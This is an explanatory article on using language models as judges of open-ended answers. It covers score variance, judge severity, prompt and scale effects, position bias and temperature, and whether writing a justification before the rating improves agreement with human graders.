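# Language models as judges of open-ended answers: justification before the rating, reference answers and score ratios

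## How a language model grades an open-ended answer

LLM-as-a-judge is the practice of using a large language model (LLM), a program that continues text one small piece at a time, to assess the quality of another text. That text usually comes from a second language model, but it can also be a student's essay or a clinical summary. The assessing model is called the judge, and the text it assesses is called the candidate. A judge either gives the candidate a number or picks the better of two candidates, and it often adds a few sentences of justification.

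According to *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), language models are mainly used as judges to rank the outputs of language models, fill public leaderboards and train reward models, whose scores guide the training of other models. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) describes their growing use in grading student essays, and *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews medical applications.

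### Open-ended answers and the failure of word counting

A program can grade some answers without a judge, by matching a multiple-choice answer against a key or running code to see whether it works. Essays, advice and research reports can't be checked this way because many different texts would be acceptable. According to *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021), two replies to the same prompt can differ in wording and even in meaning and still be equally valid. But the quality of such answers is more than a matter of taste. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) collected 413 business problems that 47 professionals wrote from cases they had worked on. None of the problems has a single perfect answer, but people in the field can tell when an answer meets their professional standard.

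Before researchers used language models as judges, they mostly scored free text by counting the words it shared with a reference text written by a person. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, computes the share of the candidate text's runs of one, two, three and four consecutive words that also occur in the reference, with a separate share for each length. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result for short candidates. Because a geometric mean multiplies its terms, the whole score is zero if any share is zero, unless the software applies smoothing. ROUGE-L, from text summarisation, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

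Both measures assume that a good answer resembles the reference. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) shows how easily that assumption fails. In one example, a speaker suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply declines and asks for something active, while the candidate reply accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. Both replies are sensible, but the candidate's BLEU score is 0.

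The same paper compared overlap scores with human ratings using correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, with 0 for no relation. On replies from Twitter, the best overlap measure reached a rank correlation of 0.36, which fell to 0.20 when the researchers removed punctuation and very common words. On chats about the Ubuntu operating system, no measure correlated significantly with the ratings. The human ratings were too consistent to explain these low correlations. When Liu and colleagues split the raters into two random groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95.

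Ten years later, Arnal and colleagues ran a similar check on 32 of their business questions. Across individual answers, shared wording correlated weakly with the experts' ratings, at 0.27 for BLEU and 0.37 for ROUGE. But neither measure was useful for ranking the models. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 tied exactly on both, although the experts rated them 3.78, 3.57 and 3.30 out of 5. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest BLEU score, but the experts placed it third.

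Overlap measures work reasonably well on some long answers. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, found correlations of about 0.7 between overlap measures and human grades on 45 solutions. Some correlation was inevitable, because the human graders marked against the same reference solution that the overlap measures used. But the result does suggest that a wide range of good answers, rather than length alone, makes word counting unreliable.

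### One grading call

A language model can grade an answer by following instructions, without a reference text. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes judging as a function with four inputs: the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item to evaluate and, optionally, a reference. The function returns a result, an explanation and sometimes feedback on how to improve the text.

In practice, all the inputs go into one block of text. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a typical prompt for grading single answers. The prompt instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, names the criteria (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail), and requires a short explanation followed by a rating from 1 to 10 in double square brackets. The user's question and the candidate answer come after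 these instructions, with labels marking where each begins and ends.

The judge then continues this text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. The software picks one token and adds it to the end, and the judge computes the probabilities for the next one. The same process generates first the explanation and then the number in brackets.

Finally, an ordinary program finds the brackets in the output and copies what is inside. This step can fail if the model doesn't follow the required format. In an early test of pairwise judging by Zheng and colleagues, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 broke the format in between 1.2% and 3.8% of cases, depending on the prompt, and GPT-4 never did. Newer judges rarely break it. Sunkavalli had twelve judges grade essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and asked for five sub-scores in JSON, a format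 that programs can read directly. Every judge returned readable output every time, but some of the scores were invalid. The exam awards each sub-score in steps of 40, and a judge occasionally gave a 100. Sunkavalli's program moved such values to the nearest permitted step and rounded ties down, so a 100 became an 80. Rules like these affect the final scores, but researchers seldom mention them when they publish scores.

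### The rating as a random draw

Suppose a judge is about to give its rating and assigns a probability of 0.5 to a 7, 0.4 to an 8 and 0.1 to a 6. These probabilities make up the score distribution. The program that reads the output normally receives only one number from it. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that keeping only the most likely rating loses a lot of information, because an answer with 0.5 on the 7 and 0.4 on the 8 gets the same score as an answer with 0.99 on the 7.

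Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how wide such distributions are. They had GPT-4o rate answers from 1 to 9 without giving a justification. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, was 0.10 to 0.12 of the scale's length, or a little under one point.

How the software draws from the distribution depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature T it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Low temperatures favour the likeliest rating and high ones flatten the differences. At temperature 0, the limiting case, the software always takes the likeliest token. For the example above this gives:

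| Temperature | Chance of a 6 | Chance of a 7 | Chance of an 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 60% | 38% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 19% | 43% | 38% |

Temperature affects every token, not only the rating. If the judge writes a justification first, the wording of the justification varies from run to run, and the score distribution varies with it.

*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to score how much a reply flatters the user, on a scale from −10 to +10, and graded each of 30 replies five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of a reply's five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. At temperature 0.5 the median standard deviation was zero, so at least half of the replies received the same score all five times.

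The 0.07 at temperature 0 is small but not zero. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) explains that a hosted model can vary without any random draw because the provider processes many users' requests in batches, and because some models route text through different internal components from one run to the next. Yagubyan had two small, now dated OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs of answers repeatedly. At temperature 1, an average of 13.3% and 13.9% of verdicts differed from the judge's own most common verdict on that pair. At temperature 0, the figures were 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to the provider's hardware and batching. However, the experiment also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so some of the variation may come from position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because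 of where it appears in the prompt.

### Three grading formats and their costs

Zheng and colleagues distinguished three ways to prompt a judge model. In single-answer grading, or pointwise scoring, the judge gives one answer a numerical score. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. In reference-guided grading, the prompt also includes a reference answer known or presumed to be of high quality. A reference answer can be added to either of the other two formats, and the paper prints a prompt for each case.

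Scoring n answers to a question pointwise takes n calls, while comparing every pair takes n(n−1)/2, which is 45 for ten answers and 4,950 for a hundred. To guard against position bias, Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won twice, which doubles the number of calls. Their benchmark had six models answer 80 questions, so one round of answers needs 480 calls for pointwise scoring, 1,200 for pairwise comparison, or 2,400 for comparison in both orders.

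Comparing answers in pairs takes more calls, but it can detect smaller differences. A judge may give two good answers an 8 each and still pick one when it sees them side by side. Zheng and colleagues also expected absolute scores to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes. Later evidence shows at least that absolute scores can shift. Sunkavalli found that replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average grade for the same essays by 133 points out of 1,000.

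One can turn pointwise scores into comparisons by declaring the higher-scored answer the winner, but the result may differ from that of a direct comparison. Li and colleagues warn that an answer with a 5 may lose to an answer with a 4 when the judge sees both, and that a judge may prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. How often the two formats conflict depends a good deal on whether ties count. When GPT-4 graded the first-round answers of Zheng and colleagues in both formats, the results agreed in 97% of the cases where each format produced a winner, but in only 70% when ties were included. A win in a direct comparison may also mean very little. The pairs in Yagubyan's experiment differed in average pointwise score by only 0.19 or 0.36 points out of 10, depending on the judge, yet the same judges still picked winners in pairwise mode.

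Using a reference answer adds few or no model calls, but each question needs its own reference. For mathematics problems, Zheng and colleagues let the judge model write its own. References written by experts are expensive, and Arnal and colleagues obtained them for only 33 of their 413 questions.

### Steady scores and valid scores

A steady score comes out the same every time the same judge grades the same answer with the same prompt. The spread between such repeats is the repeat variance. A valid score measures what its user wants to know, here the quality of the answer. It helps to write a score as a sum:

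score = quality + the judge's general offset + the judge's error on this answer + random variation

Repeating the call changes only the last term. A judge can therefore be very steady and wrong by the same amount every time.

Sunkavalli's twelve judges behaved much like this. The study graded 977 ENEM essays at least three times per judge and computed a dependability coefficient, which measures how reproducible a judge's scores are on a scale from 0 to 1. Nine judges reached the study's threshold of 0.80 with a single call, and the other three reached it with two. Yet the judges' average grades ranged from 30 points above the human reference to 189 points below it, on a scale of 1,000. Setting the temperature to 0 changed these averages by at most 9 points for the eleven judges still online. The human reference is imperfect because it pools grades from websites that do not document their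 graders, but the 219-point gap between the harshest and most lenient judges does not depend on it. On English essays that two trained people had each marked, the two people differed by about 1% of the scale on average, while the judges were spread over 15% to 33% of it.

*The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) also found, with other models, that repeated calls agreed closely, and that this agreement reflected stable scoring patterns, whether or not they were correct. In the physics study, the judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, missed the correct mark by an average of 18.5% to 19.7% of the available marks without a model solution, and raising the temperature from 0 to 0.8 made hardly any difference. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) likewise found that temperature had little effect on agreement with human graders.

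The opposite also occurs, where single scores are unsteady but the overall ordering is sound. In the flattery experiment, the variance between repeated scores grew sharply with temperature, but the rank correlation between a reply's average score and its intended level of flattery stayed near 0.88. The test was easy because the replies came from three widely separated levels (outright rejection, neutral and extreme flattery), and a point of noise on a 21-point scale rarely moves a reply from one level to the next. The same noise would scramble the order of answers that were nearly equal in quality.

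Researchers most often check validity by correlating the judge's scores with those of people. In the 13 medical studies that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* compares, the correlation with experts ranges from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. The correlation shows whether the judge ranks answers in roughly the same order as the experts, but not whether its scores are too high or too low, because taking 100 points off every grade leaves the correlation unchanged. Sunkavalli's twelve judges, both lenient and harsh, all had correlations with the human grades between 0.47 and 0.56. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays would have passed on the human reference grades but failed on those of Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the harsh judges.

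## Where unstable scores come from

A judge's score can change because the judge model changes, because the prompt or the scale changes, because two answers swap places, or by chance. The sum in the previous section combined several of these causes in one offset. Written out in full, it becomes:

score = quality + judge severity + prompt and scale effects + position effect + the judge's error on this answer + random error

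Severity, a term from research on exam graders, means how harsh or lenient a judge is in general. The position effect matters mainly when the prompt contains two answers.

Suppose a user sends the same prompt to the same judge k times and averages the scores. Random error takes a new value in every call, so high and low values partly cancel. Its standard deviation shrinks by a factor of √k, to a third of its size after nine calls. The other terms keep the same value in all k calls, so the average still contains them in full. They need other remedies:

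| Term | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| Judge severity | Averaging over different judges, or subtracting an offset estimated from answers that people have graded |
| Prompt and scale effects | Averaging over several wordings, or comparing only scores from the same prompt and scale |
| Position effect | Judging both orders |
| The judge's error on this answer | Averaging over different judges |
| Random error | Repeating the call |

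### How much repetition can remove

Repeating the grading helps little when sources of variation other than random error are large. Sunkavalli split the variance of the Brazilian essay grades, collected at temperature 0.7, into its sources. Differences between the essays and their topics accounted for about 60%, judge severity for 16.7%, the judges' errors on particular essays for 14.3%, and random error for only 7.8%.

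These figures imply that a single grade from a randomly chosen judge typically differs by 98 points out of 1,000 from the average grade all the judges would give the essay. Averaging ten calls to the same judge would reduce this difference to 89 points, and no number of calls would bring it below 88.

Benchmarks average over many questions, but this doesn't remove severity either. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, derived the variance of a model's average score when the model answers n questions m times each, and K judges from a panel of T score every answer:

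variance = Q/n + G/(nm) + E/(nmK) + (J/K) × (T − K)/(T − 1)

Here Q is the variance between questions, G the variance between repeated answers to the same question, and J the variance in severity between judges. E is the remaining variance, including random error. The severity term contains neither n nor m because a judge adds the same offset to every score it gives, and averaging those scores leaves the offset unchanged. The term disappears only if the whole panel scores every answer.

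Zhu and colleagues estimated these quantities on the 80 questions of Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench, using five models as judges and scores from 1 to 10. For the answers of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, J was 0.95. With one answer per question and one judge, the other three terms added up to 0.04. Doubling the number of questions would halve the 0.04 but leave the 0.95 unchanged. Quality here means the five judges' average score, so these figures don't include any bias that all five share.

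### Random error

Researchers isolate random error by repeating a call without changing anything. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve open-weight judges rate responses to 5,000 prompts, ten times each, at temperature 0.7. For the two most consistent judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, 70% to 80% of the ratings matched the judge's most common rating for that response. For Llama 8B and Prometheus-v2 7B, only 40% to 50% did.

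In Yagubyan's experiment, the scores for one answer over 50 calls at temperature 1 had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on a 10-point scale. A single score therefore has a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, too wide to tell an 8 from a 9. Random error made up 44.7% of the variance in these scores. That share would be lower in a set of answers that varied more in quality, because Yagubyan chose pairs in which both answers were good.

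In pairwise comparison, random error mostly affects close cases. About 14% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority, but the rate was 2.9% on 14 of the 29 questions and 23.6% on the other 15. Those 15 were mostly about coding, writing and reasoning. Across all questions, a majority vote needed eleven calls to match the 50-call majority 95% of the time.

Random error matters less in an average over many items. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues had GPT-4o Mini score 200 items per task ten times on each of four metrics, such as whether an answer stays faithful to its source. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ten scores for an item had an average standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the metric. Averaging over 200 items divides random error by about 14, so the 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores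 were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide. Neighbouring models in the ranking still often differed by no more than the width of these intervals, and Dalerci and colleagues recommend reading the ranking as broad tiers.

These calls ran at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, so the figures cannot be compared directly with those of Girrbach and colleagues.

### Differences between judges

Dalerci and colleagues also had three judges, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral-Large-3, score the same items. The standard deviation between judges was 0.100 to 0.221, two to four times as large as the spread between repeated calls to one judge. The judges differed partly because some were stricter than others. On faithfulness, Mistral-Large-3 gave an average score of 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini gave 0.823.

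But the judges also ranked the items differently, with average rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.68, which a constant offset can't cause. In the individual cases the researchers read, GPT-4o Mini marked an answer as unfaithful unless the source stated the causal link explicitly, while Llama, under the same instruction, accepted answers that followed from the meaning of the source. In the sum, such differences belong to the judge's error on a particular answer.

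Yagubyan found a similar pattern in pairwise verdicts. At temperature 1, about 86% of each judge's single verdicts matched its own majority over 50 calls, but the two judges' majorities matched each other on only 22 of 29 questions (76%). Taking majorities had already removed much of the random error, so most of the remaining disagreement probably comes from the judges themselves. The estimate is rough because both judges came from OpenAI and, with only 29 questions, the true agreement rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 58% and 88%.

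The choice of judge can also decide which model wins a benchmark. In the MT-Bench experiment by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B's answers averaged 8.02 when Qwen judged them itself and 5.99 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Qwen tied for first place on its own scores but came last on the average of all five judges. The other four judges gave first place to three different models.

### The wording of the prompt

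Yagubyan wrote two prompts with the same meaning and tried both on ten questions with each judge. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of 20 cases. Each majority came from only 20 calls, so some of these verdicts were probably close enough to change on a rerun with the same prompt.

The same change of prompt affects different judges differently. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) compared several ways of prompting and attributed 8.7% of the variance in scores to the judge and 1.2% to the prompting strategy alone. Another 5.6% came from the interaction between the two, meaning the part of a prompt's effect that differs from judge to judge. Gemma 27B, for example, was harsher than the other judges only with a plain prompt. So no single correction for a given prompt would work for every judge.

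Even the order of judges from lenient to harsh can depend on the wording of the grading instructions. When Sunkavalli paraphrased them, the old and new orders had a rank correlation of 0.89 for the Portuguese essays but only 0.56 for the English ones.

### The scale

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, kept the prompt, the answers and the judge fixed and changed only the range of permitted scores. The judge, GPT-5-mini, graded the same answers on thirteen ranges at temperature 0. Some were common, such as 0 to 5 or 0 to 100, and others were deliberately odd, such as 0.74 to 1.48. The researchers then converted every score to a common scale:

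converted score = 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The converted scores varied with the range. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, the average was 97.4 with a range of 0 to 5, 93.3 with 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, and 89.9 with 0.74 to 1.48. Across six benchmarks, 14.2% of individual scores differed by more than 10 points from the corresponding score on the 0-to-5 range, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. Rounding and random error may explain some of these differences.

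The largest shifts came from the judge's tendency to give certain numbers. When the range was 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave a 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, which converts to 80 on a 100-point scale. On the 0-to-5 range, it gave a 5 in 78.9% of cases, which converts to 100. With a range of the same width but a round maximum, 6.0 to 7.0, 16% of scores differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0-to-100 range, compared with 81.5% for 6.2 to 7.2.

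Kim and colleagues tried to fix this by telling the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct, perfect answer. With the 6.2-to-7.2 range, the instruction cut the share of large deviations from 64.8% to 3.2% on mathematics problems, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard. It probably helped more on mathematics because a judge can recognise a fully correct solution to an equation more easily than a perfect reply to an open-ended request.

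Stronger judges were usually less sensitive to the score range. Between the ranges 0.74 to 1.48 and 0 to 5, 12.7% of GPT-5.4's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's.

Kim and colleagues ranked eight models on Arena-Hard and on a set of mathematics problems, using six score ranges. They got the same order every time, even though two of the ranges lowered the Arena-Hard average by more than 9 points. A user can therefore compare models scored on the same range, but a score of 90 on one range may not mean the same as a score of 90 on another.

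### Score compression and ties

When good and bad answers receive nearly the same score, an error of a given size, whatever its source, is more likely to reverse their order. Girrbach and colleagues found this score compression in language model judges, whose ratings cluster near the top of the scale. Each prompt in their data came with a preferred and a rejected response. On a scale from 1 to 10, the preferred responses often averaged above 8, but Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1 gave the rejected ones between 7 and 8 on average.

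With whole-number ratings, compression also produces ties. If one answer deserves a 4.3 and another a 3.8, both get a 4. To see how often this happens, Girrbach and colleagues compared the judges' scores with GPT-4's preferences. Strict agreement counts a pair only if the response that GPT-4 preferred gets the higher score, while lenient agreement also counts ties. The gap between the two is the share of ties, and whatever is missing from lenient agreement is the share of pairs in the opposite order:

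| Judge | Scale | Same order as GPT-4 (strict) | Tie | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B | 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The low strict figures on the five-point scale come mostly from ties. Llama 70B rarely contradicted GPT-4, but it gave both responses the same score in more than 40% of pairs.

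A finer scale reduces the number of ties, but it only helps if the judge can tell the answers apart. Llama 70B had 15 percentage points fewer ties on the ten-point scale, and most of the change went to the correct order. InternLM2.5 20B had 35 points fewer, but the correct and the opposite order gained almost equally, as they would if the ties had been broken at random. The correct order was based on GPT-4's preferences, so the comparison doesn't show how people would have ranked the responses. Averaging and probability-weighted scores also break ties, and they may likewise do so without favoring the correct order.

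Sunkavalli describes another kind of compression, in which judges are too generous to weak essays and too harsh on strong ones. To avoid a statistical artefact, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one human grader's marks and compared the judges with a second grader. The pattern appeared in two of the four sets of essays, was absent in the third and was reversed in the fourth. Where it occurs, subtracting a fixed number for severity won't correct the scores.

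### Position bias

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured position bias in 21 judges by showing them each MT-Bench pair in both orders. Every answer appears once in each position, so an unbiased judge should choose the first position half of the time. The deviation from one half ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, which chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time.

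Some verdicts that change when the answers are swapped would have changed anyway, because of random error. To correct for this in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed without a swap. In October 2026, after this correction, swapping the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for five current models, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, both older models.

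Some judges still have a position bias. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. All eight were biased, by up to 24 verdicts in 100, although every prompt told them to ignore the order. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight language models compared advertisements placed in chatbot answers, and on average 31.4% of their verdicts were inconsistent when the order was swapped. That figure includes random changes, and many of the comparisons were matters of taste, where a small influence can change the verdict.

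The strength of the bias depends on the task as well as the judge. With GPT-4o-mini, Norman and colleagues found that swapping the answers changed 12.7% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 38% on JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that the same model gave contradictory verdicts on 78.7% of the pairs in one set of long texts. The direction of the bias also varies. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined pairs of summaries on which Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent verdicts after a swap. The judge chose the summary shown second both times in 794 cases and the one shown first both times in one case.

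Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favours the first answer, but this evidence is weak because the answers labelled A all came from GPT-4o-mini itself. The judge may have preferred its own writing.

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge the pair in both orders. Suppose a judge would give answer X a 55% chance of winning on its merits, but adds 15 percentage points for whichever answer comes first. X then gets 70% when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. Averaging the two cancels the position effect and gives 55%. Repeating the call a hundred times with X first would not remove the effect, because each call would still give about 70%.

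If the judge returns only a verdict, X wins when the answers are shown in one order and loses when they are swapped. Under Zheng and colleagues' rule, neither answer then counts as the winner. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also queries the judge in both orders, after three smaller models gave contradictory verdicts on 25.3% to 76.2% of pairs.

Judging each pair in both orders corrects only the position effect. For the typed decision models in the study by Lukassen and colleagues, averaging the probabilities from the two orders changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points. Judging each pair only once, in a random order, halves the number of judgments. Over a large benchmark, this roughly balances the advantage of coming first, but the bias remains in each verdict.

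Position can also matter when the judge scores one answer at a time, because the prompt often lists the possible scores with a description of each. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests for this effect by rotating the list so that every score appears equally often in each position.

### What temperature 0 hides

Repeated scores hardly vary at temperature 0, but the judge's uncertainty remains. In the earlier example, the probabilities were 0.1 for a 6, 0.5 for a 7 and 0.4 for an 8, so the average rating is 7.3. Repeated calls at temperature 1 would show the spread around that average, but at temperature 0 every call returns a 7. The score for this answer is then always 0.3 below the average, and repeating the call can't reveal or reduce that error.

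At temperature 0, the score can also become more sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Suppose a new wording moves 0.1 of the probability from 7 to 8. The average score rises by only 0.1, but the score at temperature 0 can jump from 7 to 8.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove a judge's severity, its position bias, or the effects of prompt and scale, because none of these comes from random sampling. Norman and colleagues ran all their tests at temperature 0. Of the judges they tested, Qwen 3 8B had both the highest reliability across repeated runs, at 0.992 out of 1, and the strongest position bias. The two can occur together because a judge that always picked the first answer would score 1 on the same reliability test.

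## Asking for the justification before the rating

A judge can write its justification before the rating, after it, or not at all. Many prompts ask for it first, including the MT-Bench prompt of Zheng and colleagues. Writing the justification first could make scores steadier, bring them closer to human ratings, or make them easier to audit. The evidence is different for each of these claims.

### What the order changes

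Suppose a user asks how to prepare for a job interview, and the answer to be graded is "Read about the company, and get a good night's sleep." The table shows two ways to end a prompt asking a model to grade this answer from 1 to 10, with an invented output for each.

| Order | End of the prompt | Possible output |
|---|---|---|
| Justification first | Return JSON with the fields "reasons" and "score", in that order. | {"reasons": "Both tips are sensible, but the answer leaves out practising likely questions.", "score": 5} |
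| Rating first | Return JSON with the fields "score" and "reasons", in that order. | {"score": 7, "reasons": "Both tips are sensible, but the answer leaves out practising likely questions."} |

A language model computes each token from the text before it. In the first output, the remark about practising comes before the rating and can lower it. In the second, the judge writes the same remark after the 7, so a user could cut off the output after the number and get the same rating.

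With x for the prompt, e for the explanation and r for the rating, the two orders are:

justification first: P(r | x) = Σ P(e | x) × P(r | x, e), summed over all possible explanations

rating first: the judge draws r from P(r | x), then e from P(e | x, r)

If a model's probabilities were perfectly coherent, asking for the justification first would not change how often it gave each rating. Real models aren't perfectly coherent, partly because they do a fixed amount of computation per token. Writing the justification first lets the model work through the answer and use intermediate results, instead of computing the rating in a single step. But mistakes in the justification also stay in the text and can affect the rating.

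In a rating-first prompt, the model still receives the request for an explanation before it generates the rating. The request can therefore change the rating, even though the explanation, which comes after it, can't.

In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) tested whether scores change when a model gives its reasons first. They had four OpenAI models grade 25 sets of machine-written dialogues for problems such as repetition and contradictions, ten times each. A score of 1 meant no problems and 10 meant severe ones. An early version of GPT-4 gave an average of 3.13 when it returned only a score, 3.26 when reasons followed the score, and 5.34 when reasons came first. The reasons were similar in both orders. With a later version of GPT-4, the averages for the same three conditions were 6.74, 7.69 and 7.54, so asking for reasons affected the score more than their position did.

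The prompt asked for a list of issues and gave their number more weight than their impact. A judge that has already listed the issues can base its rating on how many there are, which may explain the harsher scores. The differences shrank when the researchers removed the special rules for one set of dialogues. They didn't compare the scores with human ratings, so the experiment can't show which order was more accurate.

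### Agreement with human ratings in 2023

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, did make that comparison. Their judge was ChatGPT, using a version of GPT-3.5 that is now long out of date. It rated news summaries from the SummEval dataset and conversational replies from the Topical-Chat dataset, both of which include human ratings. For each item and each quality, the researchers averaged the ratings from 20 outputs.

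They compared four prompts. One demanded only a number. Another asked an ordinary question, such as how coherent the text was on a given scale, and left the form of the reply open. The other two asked for a rating followed by an explanation, or an analysis followed by a rating. The table shows the correlations with human ratings:

| Quality rated | Number only | Open reply | Rating, then explanation | Analysis, then rating |
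|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: coherence | 0.344 | 0.460 | 0.557 | 0.635 |
| Summaries: consistency | 0.328 | 0.476 | 0.473 | 0.537 |
| Summaries: fluency | 0.361 | 0.477 | 0.451 | 0.479 |
| Summaries: relevance | 0.353 | 0.324 | 0.509 | 0.444 |
| Replies: naturalness | 0.408 | 0.464 | 0.524 | 0.573 |
| Replies: coherence | 0.443 | 0.524 | 0.477 | 0.486 |
| Replies: engagingness | 0.557 | 0.611 | 0.567 | 0.628 |
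| Replies: groundedness | 0.358 | 0.563 | 0.580 | 0.725 |
| Average | 0.394 | 0.487 | 0.517 | 0.563 |

Asking for the analysis before the rating gave the highest average correlation, 0.169 above asking for a number alone. Most of that gain can't have come from the analysis, because asking for the rating first and an explanation afterwards also raised the average correlation, by 0.123, and an explanation written after the rating comes too late to affect it.

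Chiang and Lee suggest that a model that has to explain its rating tends to choose one that is easy to explain, and that such ratings are closer to human ones. Their own open-reply prompt casts doubt on this, because it achieved more than half of the full gain without asking for an explanation, and ChatGPT mostly replied with a bare number. Adding a request for an explanation after the rating raised the correlation for four qualities and lowered it for the other four. A simpler possibility is that the number-only prompt was badly worded. A better test would vary only whether the model is told that an explanation must follow.

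The advantage of analysis first over explanation afterwards is also uncertain. Analysis first had the higher correlation for seven of the eight qualities, but Chiang and Lee did not find either order significantly better. On the summaries, the advantage disappears with Kendall's tau, a correlation based only on how the ratings rank, not on the distances between them. Averaged over the four qualities, tau was 0.36 for both orders, compared with 0.21 when the model gave only a number.

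They also tested a technique from an earlier method called G-Eval, in which the model first turns the criteria into a list of evaluation steps that stays the same for every answer. With number-only ratings, the steps raised the correlation for coherence of summaries from 0.344 to 0.450 but lowered it for fluency. On the replies, they made little difference or lowered it. The steps often just paraphrased the instructions, so they gave the judge little new information.

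### Critique before or after the verdict

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the same formats using newer models. The judges checked medical and scientific answers against a list of criteria and gave a true-or-false verdict on each criterion. They wrote a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all.

The researchers then used the verdicts to train small language models. During training, a model writes eight answers to each question. An answer's reward is the weighted share of the criteria it meets, and the training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

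Across two trained models, two judges and four test sets, writing the critique after the verdict gave the best result, or tied for it, in 12 of 16 comparisons. The advantage depended heavily on the judge. With Qwen2.5-3B, the smaller judge, this order was best or tied in all eight comparisons and beat critique-first by an average of 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. With GPT-OSS-20B, it was best or tied in only four of eight, and its average lead over critique-first was less than 0.001.

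Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that weaker judges write inaccurate critiques, which skew their verdicts. The difference between the two judges fits this explanation. Another experiment, with a 7-billion-parameter model as both the judge and the model being trained, gave less clear results. Putting the critique last did better on three test sets, by 0.001 to 0.009, and worse on the fourth, by 0.035.

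Critique-last also gave the most accurate verdicts in five of eight settings. However, a majority vote of three stronger language models determined which verdicts counted as correct, so this is little evidence of agreement with people. Critique-last was more lenient than critique-first. It recognised more of the criteria that an answer met but missed more of those that the answer failed.

Training on less accurate judgments sometimes produced better models. When the researchers replaced true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, GPT-OSS-20B judged less accurately in all four settings, but the models trained on its ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons. The accuracy figures are only roughly comparable, because a rating can earn partial credit for being close. Still, the result makes sense, because training uses only the differences between the eight rewards, and ratings produce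 fewer ties.

Fewer ties didn't guarantee better training either. When GPT-OSS-20B judged medical answers to train Qwen3-1.7B, it gave equal rewards to 69.4% of answer pairs without a critique and 34.8% when the critique came first. The resulting models performed almost equally well, scoring 0.323 and 0.321 on one medical test and 0.262 and 0.261 on the other.

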